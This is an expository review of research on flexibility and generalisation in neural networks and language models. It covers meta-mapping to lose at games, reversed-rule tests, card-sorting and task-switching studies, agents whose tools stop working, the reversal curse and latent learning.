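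Giving the network an extra input for the goal solves only part of the problem. Generalisation usually relies on similar situations calling for similar actions. When the goal changes from winning to losing, the screen looks the same but the right action is the opposite, so a network that repeats what worked in the most similar past situation will keep playing to win. To lose on purpose, it must have learned how losing relates to winning.

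Lake and colleagues thought people can do this because they build a model of how the game works and use it to plan for any goal, much as the Schema Network made new plans when the paddle moved. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while the DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that machines would also need such prior knowledge and a way to use it.

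### Turning one task into another

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, proposed a way to change goals without planning. They represent each task as a vector of 512 numbers and train a network to turn one task's vector into another's. They call such a change of task a meta-mapping.

Suppose the task is poker. An example network receives some hands, each with a bet and the resulting reward. It turns each example into a list of numbers, keeps the largest number in each position across all the examples, and processes the result into a task vector t. A hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network, turns t into weights for a small task network T. The system can now play a new hand:

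estimated rewards = D( T_t( P(hand) ) )

Here P is a network that converts the cards into numbers, T_t is the task network with the weights for task t, and D is a decoder that turns the result into an expected reward for each possible bet. Changing t changes how the system plays, but the trained weights of all the other networks stay the same.

A meta-mapping works in the same way, except that its inputs and outputs are task vectors. To infer "try to lose", the example network receives pairs of vectors in place of hands and rewards. One pair might be the vectors for winning and losing at blackjack. From these pairs it produces a vector m, and the hypernetwork turns m into weights for T. The task network can then convert winning into losing:

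t(losing at poker) = T_m( t(winning at poker) )

The system feeds the new vector back into the hypernetwork and plays poker to lose, which it has never done before. A separate language network can also produce m from a description such as "switch to losing".

During training, the system receives some of the pairs and has to work out others. For example, it might infer m from two games and apply it to winning at blackjack. Training then reduces the squared distance between the output and the vector the system has learned for losing at blackjack. Poker never appears among the pairs for this meta-mapping.

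The same example network, hypernetwork and task network process both hands of cards and whole tasks. Lampinen and McClelland call this design homoiconic, after programming languages in which programs can treat other programs as data. An early version of the work, *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping* (2019), contrasts the method with systems that build a new task representation from scratch and so discard much of what they learned about the old task.

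### An example with polynomials

The simplest experiments used polynomials in four variables, w, x, y and z. The task was to calculate the value of one polynomial, such as x + 1, at any given point. The system received some points with their values, but not the formula.

Suppose the meta-mapping is "multiply by 3". The system might receive the task vectors for x + 1 and 3x + 3 as one pair, and those for w² and 3w² as another. If it infers the right change and applies it to the vector for y − 2, the resulting vector should make the task network calculate 3y − 6, even if the system has never encountered that polynomial.

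Lampinen and McClelland prove that we can't represent every change as a fixed list of numbers added to the task vector. If we write the polynomial a + bx as the pair (a, b), then x is (0, 1). Adding 1 gives (1, 1), and doubling that gives (2, 2), which is 2x + 2. Doubling first gives (0, 2), and adding 1 then gives (1, 2), which is 2x + 1. The result depends on the order of the changes, which couldn't happen if each change added a fixed list of numbers. A meta-mapping therefore has to be a function that can move different tasks by different amounts.

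The researchers trained the system on 20 changes, including multiplying by −3, −1 or 3 and rearranging the variables, with 60 pairs for each. On new polynomials it scored 89.0 per cent, where 100 means no error and 0 means no better than always answering zero. It scored only 4.3 per cent when it used the old task vector unchanged. A version with separate networks for tasks and meta-mappings scored 83.2 per cent, so sharing a network between them helped.

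They also tried 16 changes outside those 20, such as multiplying by 2. The system had to infer each change from examples, and scored 85.5 per cent on new polynomials, compared with 19.3 per cent for the unchanged vector.

### People and a network try to lose at cards

For a comparison with people, Lampinen and McClelland invented a simple form of poker. Each hand has two cards, each ranked 1 to 4 and coloured red or black. The player bets nothing, a small amount or a large amount against an unseen hand.

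The researchers recruited 40 people online, and the 19 who passed a test of the rules practised on 32 hands. They then played 24 more without seeing the results. Next, the researchers told them to try to lose for another 24 hands, again without seeing the results. Two failed a check on whether they had understood the new instruction, which left 17.

The network learned this game and four others. Each game had eight variants, depending on whether the player was trying to win or lose and on how the suits counted. The network trained on 36 of the 40 variants, all but the four losing versions of poker.

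People earned 64 per cent of the best possible expected winnings both when trying to win and when trying to lose. The network was nearly perfect at winning and reached 85 per cent at losing, so it outplayed people at both but did worse after the switch, while the average for people did not fall. That average hides large differences between individuals, and the check had removed people who misunderstood the new goal. Many of people's mistakes had little to do with the switch. For example, they often made small bets, although the best strategy is always to bet either the maximum or nothing.

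### When the description is not enough

Lampinen and McClelland also tested whether a network could do without meta-mapping if it was just given a description of each task. In one set of games, an agent moved around a small room with objects of two colours. One colour earned a point and the other lost one. In some games the agent had to pick up the good objects, and in others push them off the edge.

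Training included both versions of four colour pairs, so each colour was sometimes good and sometimes bad. With red and blue, however, red was always good in training, and blue was good in the test. A network that had learned what "green, yellow, first" and "green, yellow, second" mean could in principle infer what "red, blue, second" means.

The table shows the results as percentages of the best possible reward. In the last row, the agent had practised switching good and bad colours but never good and bad shapes.

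| New task | Meta-mapping, tasks learned from examples | Meta-mapping, tasks learned from descriptions | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing at poker | 85 | not reported | 2 |
| Picking up blue objects | 88 | 69 | −93 |
| Pushing off blue objects | 72 | 75 | −80 |
| Switching good and bad shapes | 64 | 68 | 18 |

A score of −100 in the colour games means collecting only bad objects, so the agents given only a description mostly kept choosing red objects. Early in training they had briefly scored slightly above zero on the new tasks, but their scores fell as they mastered the old ones. Meta-mapping results varied a good deal between training runs. For pushing off blue objects, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 42 to 95.

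Descriptions worked much better when the new task did not contradict the old ones. In another experiment, the system learned to recognise categories such as red triangles, and then had to apply a change such as "switch red to cyan". Meta-mapping was almost perfect after training on about 12 such changes. With 32, it could apply a colour or shape change it had never practised, and did so perfectly in 40 per cent of runs. But a network given only a description of the new category did about as well. Each new category closely resembled one from training, so the network could do well by relying on similarity.

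### A head start on later learning

An imperfect first attempt can still save a lot of practice. Lampinen and McClelland had a system trained on polynomials learn new ones by adjusting only their task vectors. The weights stayed fixed, so the new learning could not damage the old skills. They added up the error over the whole course of learning to measure how much the system got wrong before it mastered the task.

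The total was 24.6 when learning started from the vector that meta-mapping produced. The next best starting point, the average of all the trained task vectors, gave 192.9, almost eight times as much. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the total was 0.33 with meta-mapping and 9.62 when learning started from small random numbers. Reductions like these could matter for robots, whose mistakes during learning can be expensive.

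### How new was the new goal?

Poker is a new input to the meta-mapping "try to lose", just as an unfamiliar photograph is a new input to an image network. The system generalised over tasks much as other networks generalise over pictures. This supports Lampinen's argument that flexibility is a form of generalisation, in a case where the new goal contradicts the old one.

However, the system had already practised losing at four of its five games. The researchers had also chosen and supplied the pairs of winning and losing tasks. They list this as a limitation and hope that later systems will discover such relations for themselves.

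The tests on changes left out of training only partly address this objection. Multiplying by 2 is new to a system that has practised multiplying by 3, but it is the same kind of task. Switching good and bad shapes after practising only with colours is a bigger step, and the system scored lower on it. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the system could work out how to touch every ice floe exactly once. As with Lake and Baroni's invented languages, flexibility depended on the range of training.

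People may be flexible for a similar reason. Most adults have seen someone lose on purpose, and have changed their aims in many other activities. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the general principle that training on a mixture of tasks gives a network a strong inductive bias for new ones. It also gives an example of negative transfer, in which a student who relies too much on Italian when learning Spanish calls a dog *cane* instead of *perro*.

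### Asking a language model to be wrong

Users can give a language model a new goal in the prompt, without any special machinery. Agents given descriptions alone did badly in the colour games, but they had trained on only 18 tasks. Language models learn from an enormous range of text, which probably includes many accounts of people losing on purpose or giving wrong answers. But many models are then fine-tuned with rewards for correct, helpful answers, so a request to be wrong contradicts much of their later training.

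*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,012 instructions that go against such habits. Some asked a model to answer a list of easy questions but get only a certain number right, for example five out of ten. On the English versions of these, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94 per cent and Claude Opus 4 90, but GPT-4.1 scored 31 and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.

Models that reasoned before answering usually did much better. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons first scored 58 per cent in English and 95 in Chinese, while the version that answers directly scored 22 and 20. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to override the responses it learned in fine-tuning. Reasoning was not always enough, since o4-mini also reasons and scored only 56 per cent in English. Some failures may also have come from miscounting, such as getting four answers right instead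 of five.

### When losing counts as winning

A model that accepts a reversed goal may still revert to the usual one. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed finished games of noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes to 14 models that can process images, and asked who had won or lost. Half the prompts gave the usual rule and half reversed it for the same boards, for example by stating that a player with three in a row loses.

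The models were right 67.1 per cent of the time under the usual rules and 52.5 per cent under the reversed ones, where guessing would give 50. GPT-5.2 did better but also dropped, from 88.0 to 76.4 per cent. Some smaller models scored well below 50 per cent under the reversed rules, so they were often naming the player who would have been the correct answer under the usual rules. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rules.

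To test whether the words "winner" and "loser" were causing the errors, Alam replaced them with the invented labels KAP and POM. Accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1 per cent, only about two points below accuracy under the usual ones. When the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, accuracy fell back to 53.5 per cent. The models could therefore apply the reversed rule fairly well as long as the labels had no association with winning.

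Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 85.0 per cent under the usual rules and 74.1 per cent under the reversed ones, but the gap remained. Combining it with the invented labels almost closed the gap. These tests involve judging a finished game, which is simpler than playing one to lose, but a player who can't tell which outcome counts as losing is unlikely to be able to aim for it.

Alam also fine-tuned two small models on one version of the rules. They improved on that version but got worse on the opposite one, a clear case of negative transfer. When training covered both versions of two games, the models improved on both versions of the other two. This resembles the meta-mapping finding that practising a reversal in some games can help with the same reversal in others.

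### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

A model can also fall back on a learned solution when the prompt merely resembles a well-known problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. Many of the variants were trivially easy. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the standard solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that encouraged careful reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

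*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, both trained to reason, sometimes solved the familiar version of a mathematical problem even though the prompt had changed one of its conditions. A model could understand the new condition correctly and still fail to act on it.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models with people and found that models tended to look for a trick in plain questions worded like riddles, while people had the opposite bias. Overall accuracy was similar, so average scores alone would not have shown the difference. The researchers think models respond more to how often a pattern occurs in training than to what a question requires.

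### Playing a ten-year-old

Making the mistakes a particular person would make is harder than getting every answer wrong, which is a simple reversal. It is also closer to Lake and colleagues' goal of beating a friend by only a little. Developers of educational software want language models to make such mistakes so that trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11, and told them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 68.7 per cent of the answers right on average, and their scores varied widely. The models were nearly always right. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than the models did.

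*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox and argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers. That may be too pessimistic, since adults can't forget arithmetic either, yet some can play a child convincingly. The paper itself proposes giving the model an explicit list of what the pupil knows, what they can't yet do and which misconceptions they have. As of November 2026, researchers were still studying the problem, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls "competence leakage".

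A model assigned a misconception may not keep it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play pupils who had made a particular mistake, then gave them feedback that addressed the real misunderstanding, addressed a different one, or just stated that the answer was wrong. A realistic pupil should recover only after feedback on the real misunderstanding. The models tended to drop the mistake and work out the right answer whatever the feedback was, so a trainee teacher who practised on them could conclude that almost any correction works.

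## Switching rules in card sorting

In the cases so far, the learner faced a new photograph, level, combination of words or goal. Switching between familiar rules seems different. Someone who has been sorting cards by colour and now has to sort them by shape can already do both, so it is unclear what they would be generalising to. This makes switching the hardest kind of flexibility for Lampinen's account to explain.

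### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Psychologists have studied rule switching since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Four reference cards lie in front of the player, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player then gets more cards one at a time and must match each to a reference card without being told the rule. A card with two blue crosses goes with the blue circles if the rule is colour, with the yellow crosses if it is shape, and with the green stars if it is number. The tester says only whether the match was right.

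*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) uses a 64-card version of the test, in which the rule changes without warning after ten right answers in a row. Each run of ten counts as a completed category. Players usually need a few cards to find each rule, so they can complete about five categories.

A perseverative error is a mistake caused by still using the previous rule after it has changed. A player who doesn't anticipate the change has to make one such error to discover it, so even an excellent player will make about five in the whole test. Making many more than that suggests difficulty letting go of the old rule.

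### The cost of switching

Card sorting makes two demands at once, since players have to work out which rule now applies and then change over to it. Task-switching experiments remove the first demand. In a typical one, people see a digit and judge either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is larger than five, and a signal tells them which judgement to make. The switch cost is

average response time after a change of task − average response time after a repeat

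If people take 750 milliseconds after a change and 600 after a repeat, the switch cost is 150 milliseconds. Experiments repeatedly find switch costs, even with tasks that people know very well. AI agents that write code can be compared in a similar way, using success rates instead of response times. *Switch-SWE* (2026) runs each of 200 programming tasks once without interruption and once interleaved with four other unfinished tasks.

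Switching is an executive function that depends on two others. Working memory keeps the current rule in mind, and inhibition suppresses the old one. All three rely on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, and people with damage there often do badly at card sorting. Many psychologists use "cognitive flexibility" to mean switching alone, a much narrower sense than Lampinen's.

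Switch costs may be a consequence of being able to concentrate. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes models in which the current task is a stable pattern of activity in a network. Making the pattern more stable protects it from distraction and improves performance on each task, but also makes switching harder. People seem to adjust this stability to how often they expect to switch.

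### Control or generalisation?

The objection to Lampinen's account is strongest for the experiment with digits. People have done both tasks many times, and a signal tells them which one to do, yet switching still takes time. Performance seems to depend on how well they drop one rule and select the other, which looks like control rather than generalisation. The account would become true by definition if we counted every digit as a new situation just because it comes at a new moment.

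Card sorting is a less clear case of generalisation. When players are told "wrong" after ten right answers, they learn only that something has changed. To work out what to try next, they have to apply earlier experience to a different situation.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a distinction that could support the objection. A basic deep network learns to connect particular kinds of input with particular outputs, so what it has learned about pictures of trains may not help with pictures of cherries. Shea calls this content-specific computation. The alternative is to process all inputs by a common principle, whatever they are about. For example, someone who knows that the rule is colour, shape or number, and finds out that it isn't colour, can conclude that it is shape or number. The same inference works for suspects in a murder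 or faults in a car.

Shea thinks that basic networks are a good model of what people do automatically, but that deliberate thought combines both kinds of computation. Content-specific computation is quick after training, but it needs a lot of training, and learning something new can overwrite what the network learned earlier. A system that stores separate memories and compares them with the present situation can learn from a single episode, but the comparison takes longer as the number of memories grows.

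If Shea is right, deliberate switching need not depend on how much the new rule resembles the old one. That would be a problem for anyone who thinks generalisation is just responding to similar things in similar ways, but less of one for Lampinen, because a procedure that works for any content generalises very widely. Shea also describes networks that, after training on many related problems, can adjust to new rewards without any change to their weights. Training can therefore produce at least some behaviour that looks like switching.

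### Control from remembered episodes

Giallanza and colleagues go further and propose that control itself can arise from generalising over remembered episodes. At each step, their model stores a record of the stimulus, the context and the outcome. The context is a list of numbers that summarises what has been happening recently. When a new stimulus arrives, the model compares it and the current context with every stored record, and predicts the outcome from a weighted average:

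predicted outcome = (s₁·o₁ + … + sₙ·oₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

where oᵢ is the outcome in record i and sᵢ measures how well that record matches the present. In their example, a diner guesses how much they will enjoy a new dish by recalling similar dishes at similar restaurants.

Card sorting could work the same way, although Giallanza and colleagues did not simulate it. While colour is the rule, the context would favour memories of sorting by colour. After a few mistakes, the context would change and memories of sorting by shape would get more weight. The player would switch rules without a separate mechanism for choosing between them.

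In one of the tasks they did simulate, people saw a series of items and had to predict the next one. The same items appeared in two sets of sequences, so item 1 might lead to item 3 in one set and to item 4 in the other. Nobody told the participants which set was in use. Half of them practised each set in long blocks, and the other half switched sets after every sequence. Everyone then took a test that mixed the two sets at random.

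The people who had practised in blocks did almost perfectly on the mixed test, while those who had alternated stayed close to chance. The model showed the same pattern, but an ordinary recurrent network without the store of episodes showed the opposite. It learned both sets well when they alternated, but forgot one whenever practice on the other began.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers tried to identify the set in use from the model's context alone. They succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time after practice in blocks and 59.5 per cent after alternating practice, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. After practice in blocks, the model had learned to keep track of something like the current rule without being given a signal for it.

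Another simulation was closer to card sorting. People accepted or rejected objects that differed in two features, and the background picture determined which feature mattered. On a mixed test, people were right 91.8 per cent of the time after practice in blocks and 87.6 per cent after mixed practice. The model scored 82.2 and 79.3 per cent respectively.

These simulations show that a network can learn from experience a signal that functions as cognitive control. The designers did supply the separate memory and the part that tracks context, much as some designers of networks for SCAN supplied a separation between grammar and meaning. A more serious limit, which Giallanza and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models do not explain how long a switch takes. These switch costs are the best evidence for the objection. Past experience may determine which rules people know and when each comes to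 mind, while the delay in switching may come from how the brain holds on to a task.

### Too much practice with one rule

The way a learner stores its experience also affects how easily it can switch. In *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, Whitefield and Summerfield (2025) varied how long people and neural networks practised before a shift to a different kind of feature, such as from colour to shape. Both were less flexible after longer practice.

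One possible reason is that representations become compressed with practice, as they did in the networks. Compression is efficient as long as the rule stays the same, but a network that sorts only by colour can stop distinguishing shapes. If shape then becomes the rule, the network has to reorganise its representations before it can sort correctly, and this was harder after more compression.

The researchers then added a second term to the loss, which rewarded the networks for reconstructing their input. To reconstruct a card, a network has to keep information about the card's shape even if only colour matters for sorting. With this term, the networks lost less flexibility.

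Compression can also help, as it did in the simulation with background pictures, where practice in blocks led the model to give less weight to whichever feature didn't matter at the time. In that simulation, though, each feature mattered against one of the backgrounds, so the model needed to keep both. These results fit Lampinen's account well, because how easily the learner switched depended on what earlier experience had led it to keep.

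### How language models sort cards

Hao and colleagues gave the card-sorting test to three models from 2024 and to 30 healthy adults. The models received the cards either as pictures or as descriptions in words, and either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows the average number of categories completed in ten attempts. The adults averaged 4.7.

| Model | Words, direct answer | Words, reasoning first | Pictures, direct answer | Pictures, reasoning first |
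|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

When the models could reason and were given written descriptions, they did about as well as people. Claude made 6.3 perseverative errors on average and people made 6.9, neither far above the five or so that are hard to avoid. Without reasoning, the models rarely got ten cards right in a row. This fits Shea's view that deliberate thought needs more than a direct step from input to output, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that view.

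*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in six open-weight models. The study tested each model on 102 cards, with 30 different wordings of the instructions. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning because people in such experiments have to answer quickly. They were right 27 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for people in earlier studies. The models did not improve the longer a rule stayed in force, so they not only had trouble switching but also could not reliably use the feedback to find a rule in the first place.

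In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 students. Four of the models got more cards right than the students, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as they did. The four better models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the students did the reverse. Players who make few careless mistakes are left mainly with the errors that show them the rule has changed, so this pattern is not necessarily a sign of rigidity.

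### Did the models already know the test?

The card-sorting test is more than 70 years old, and descriptions of it, including the best strategy, are probably in every large model's training data. Hao and colleagues therefore disguised it as a task about alien planetary systems, with types of orbit in place of shapes, atmospheric gases in place of colours, and moons in place of the number of symbols. The models performed about the same as before, well when they reasoned and badly when they didn't.

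The disguise makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers. But the alien version keeps the same structure of three possible rules and a rule change after ten correct answers, so a model could still apply a strategy it had read about. This would be generalising from its training data, as Lampinen's account predicts, but to a case that is not very new.

The instructions can also reveal the strategy. Li and colleagues told both people and models that the rule would change occasionally and that they should adjust after an error message. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would never combine two features. When they left this sentence out, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 to 2.6 categories and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only to 4.7.

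Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a harder version with background colour as a fourth possible rule. A model completed a rule by sorting five cards correctly in a row, which earned it 5/g points, where g is the number of cards it took. The final score was the average over all the rules, with zero for any rule not completed.

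The 11 people in the study scored 0.78 on average, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. More models reached the human range on card sorting than on the study's other two tests, which measured abstract reasoning and spatial working memory. Weaker models did worse with pictures, mostly because they stopped using the right rule after finding it or returned to one that feedback had already ruled out.

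Haznitrama and colleagues also compared card sorting with an existing test of how well models cope when a conversation moves to a different task. Across ten models, the correlation between the two was only 0.24. An estimate from so few models is very uncertain, but it does not support the idea of a general switching ability that helps with every task.

### When an agent's tools stop working

An AI agent faces a more practical kind of switching when a tool it relies on stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to this problem. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and available actions. The model had to arrange meetings using three groups of tools that did the same thing under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning during a 90-turn session.

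Ye measured how often the agents completed their task in the 25 turns after a change. In some sessions the working group changed back to one that had worked earlier, and in others it changed to one that had never worked before. Ye also calculated a switching score by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column shows the score for agents instructed to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to try another group after a failure.

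| Model | Tasks completed, earlier group (%) | Tasks completed, new group (%) | Switching score | Score with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75 | 66 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 39 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had a low switching score but completed most of its tasks, because it kept calling several groups of tools at once, even when nothing had changed. That is a sensible precaution if calls are cheap, but wasteful if they are slow or expensive. Gemini more often stayed with tools that no longer worked, which is closer to perseveration.

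All four models did better when they could return to a group that had worked before. An agent that had tried the third group early on had seen it fail, which misled it once that group was the only one that worked. This is a form of negative transfer, and it suggests that switching in these agents depends on their experience, as Lampinen's account would predict.

The added instruction had an effect like that of the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, where many people could use the fortress story once told it might help. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently switch when told to, but did not do so consistently on their own. The other two models hardly improved with the instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that does well at card sorting will abandon a broken tool when it runs as an agent, especially if the test instructions warned it that the rule would change.

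## Using a learned fact for a new purpose

In the card-sorting tests, the feedback a model needed was already in its input. People and models often need to use knowledge they learned much earlier, and for a new purpose. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can later answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Language models can learn such a sentence well during training and still fail to answer the question, although they answer it easily when the sentence is in the prompt.

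### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities for *The Reversal Curse* so that the facts would be new to the models. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also described 30 more celebrities in both orders, so the models could learn that either order is possible.

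The largest model did well when a question followed the order of the training sentences. It gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in training, and the exact description 50 per cent of the time if the name had come first. When the questions reversed the order, it scored 0.1 and 0 per cent, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse. Larger models, more data and other training settings did not remove it.

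When each fact was instead given in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time. So the models could reverse a fact in the prompt, but not one stored in their weights.

This likely happens because each training step adjusts the weights only to improve the current prediction. A step on the Barrington sentence makes the description more probable after the name, but it isn't designed to help the model find the name from the description later.

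Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, on about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked for a child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Still, very large training sets may not solve the problem, since a rare fact may be stated in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem would persist even after training on the entire internet, because most names are rare.

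People also find some things harder backwards, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect this stark. A learner should not reverse every statement, since "every dog is a mammal" does not imply that every mammal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its proper inverse, such as "husband" and "wife".

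### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues' prompts contained the fact that each question was about, which made in-context learning easier than fine-tuning on thousands of sentences. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a whole set of documents or put the same set in its input. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth in the input.

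The model was almost always right on reversed questions when its input included the sentences about invented celebrities. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, although guessing among the four names offered would have given 25 per cent. It chose names that had been answers in training, whatever the question.

Other tests used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. For instance, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", it had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning beat fine-tuning here too, but by a smaller margin. In a test of logic, the model learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on this test, perhaps because it links words that occur together. These links don't help with most forms of argument, and in-context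 learning did much better.

The richest set described 110 categories of animals and objects in short encyclopaedia-style articles, again in nonsense words. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right on this set. If a model has learned that "birds include eagles" and that eagles have wings, the wings are a clue that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore milder for facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge. When the articles gave only a category's parent category, in-context learning was hardly better than fine-tuning at working out other facts about it.

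Lampinen and colleagues tested only this one model, which was not trained to reason. The nonsense words seemed to hinder in-context learning, so its advantage may be larger with ordinary text.

### Latent learning in rats

Rats can use a learned fact for a new purpose, which the fine-tuned models could not do. In experiments that H. C. Blodgett began in 1929 and Edward Tolman continued, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the rats later returned to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned locations they had no use for at the time.

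The effect does not depend on a particular kind of maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that it appeared even when doors stopped the rats from retracing their steps, though the way rats first got to know a maze strongly affected how they learned in it later. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves combined the results of many experiments and found little evidence for another well-known claim from Tolman's mazes, that rats take shortcuts they have never used.

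Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that AI systems mostly lack latent learning, and that the reversal curse is one example of this. On their account, training stores in the weights only what the training task needed, so the system can't later use whatever else the same experience implied.

### Plato and Aristotle

They describe a training example as an input x, a task cue t and the right output f(x, t). If x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and t is "Who did Plato teach?", then f(x, t) is "Aristotle". Let t′ be a different question, "Who taught Aristotle?", and let x′ be an empty input. Suppose the model has learned from other examples how to answer questions like t′. The account makes these predictions:

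| Input | Question | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" (x) | Who did Plato teach? (t) | right |
| none (x′) | Who did Plato teach? (t) | right |
| "Plato taught Aristotle" (x) | Who taught Aristotle? (t′) | right |
| none (x′) | Who taught Aristotle? (t′) | usually wrong |

Suppose a model can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" without seeing the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", and can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when it does see it. Its weights then contain the fact, and it can reverse the fact when given the sentence. That is all it needs to answer the second question without the sentence, but training on the first question didn't push the weights to store the second answer in a usable form.

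The same description fits an agent in a maze, where x is what the agent has seen and done so far, t is its goal, and f(x, t) is the best next step. If the agent passes a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid during training, it learns how to reach the pyramid but not the sphere.

The account allows for exceptions where the new answer is associated with the old one, as with the eagles and their wings. It applies only if t′ is "sufficiently different" from what the model learned. The sketch has no definition of "sufficiently different", so the threshold has to be found by experiment.

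### Codes, reversals and mazes

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from random weights, so they knew exactly what each had been trained on. In one test, a transformer learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but were never used to encode a message in the training data. The trained model could recite these entries, and it could encode messages with them when the definition was in its input. Without the definition, it almost always failed to encode them correctly.

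Another transformer learned 20,000 facts about invented entities, together with the reverses of all but 200 of them. It scored close to zero on the 200 missing reverses, so learning the other 19,800 facts in both directions had not helped it to reverse these.

In a test closer to Tolman's, agents learned to find objects in simulated mazes while seeing only the squares around them. Each maze had 20 objects, five of which were never the goal in training, although the agents often passed them. Some agents learned from rewards in 3,072 mazes and others by imitating the best routes in 100 mazes. Both groups did far worse at finding these five objects than at finding the usual goals.

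Training also required the networks to reproduce everything in their input, so they did learn the irrelevant details, but in a form that was of little use for the new task.

### Giving a model its old experiences back

The researchers then gave the networks access to past training examples by adding a few to the input before each answer. At least one contained the information the network needed. For "Who taught Aristotle?", that example might be "Plato taught Aristotle". This changes the task from the one in the last row of the table to the one in the row above it, which models can handle.

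Retrieval raised scores on the missing reverses and unused code entries from near zero to a high level. In the mazes, it made agents clearly better at finding the five objects, though they were still much better at finding the usual goals. The benefit was small on a larger version of the encyclopaedia-style test, where networks without retrieval also did fairly well if associations pointed to the answer. Adding irrelevant examples instead of relevant ones did not help, nor did training on more examples at a time.

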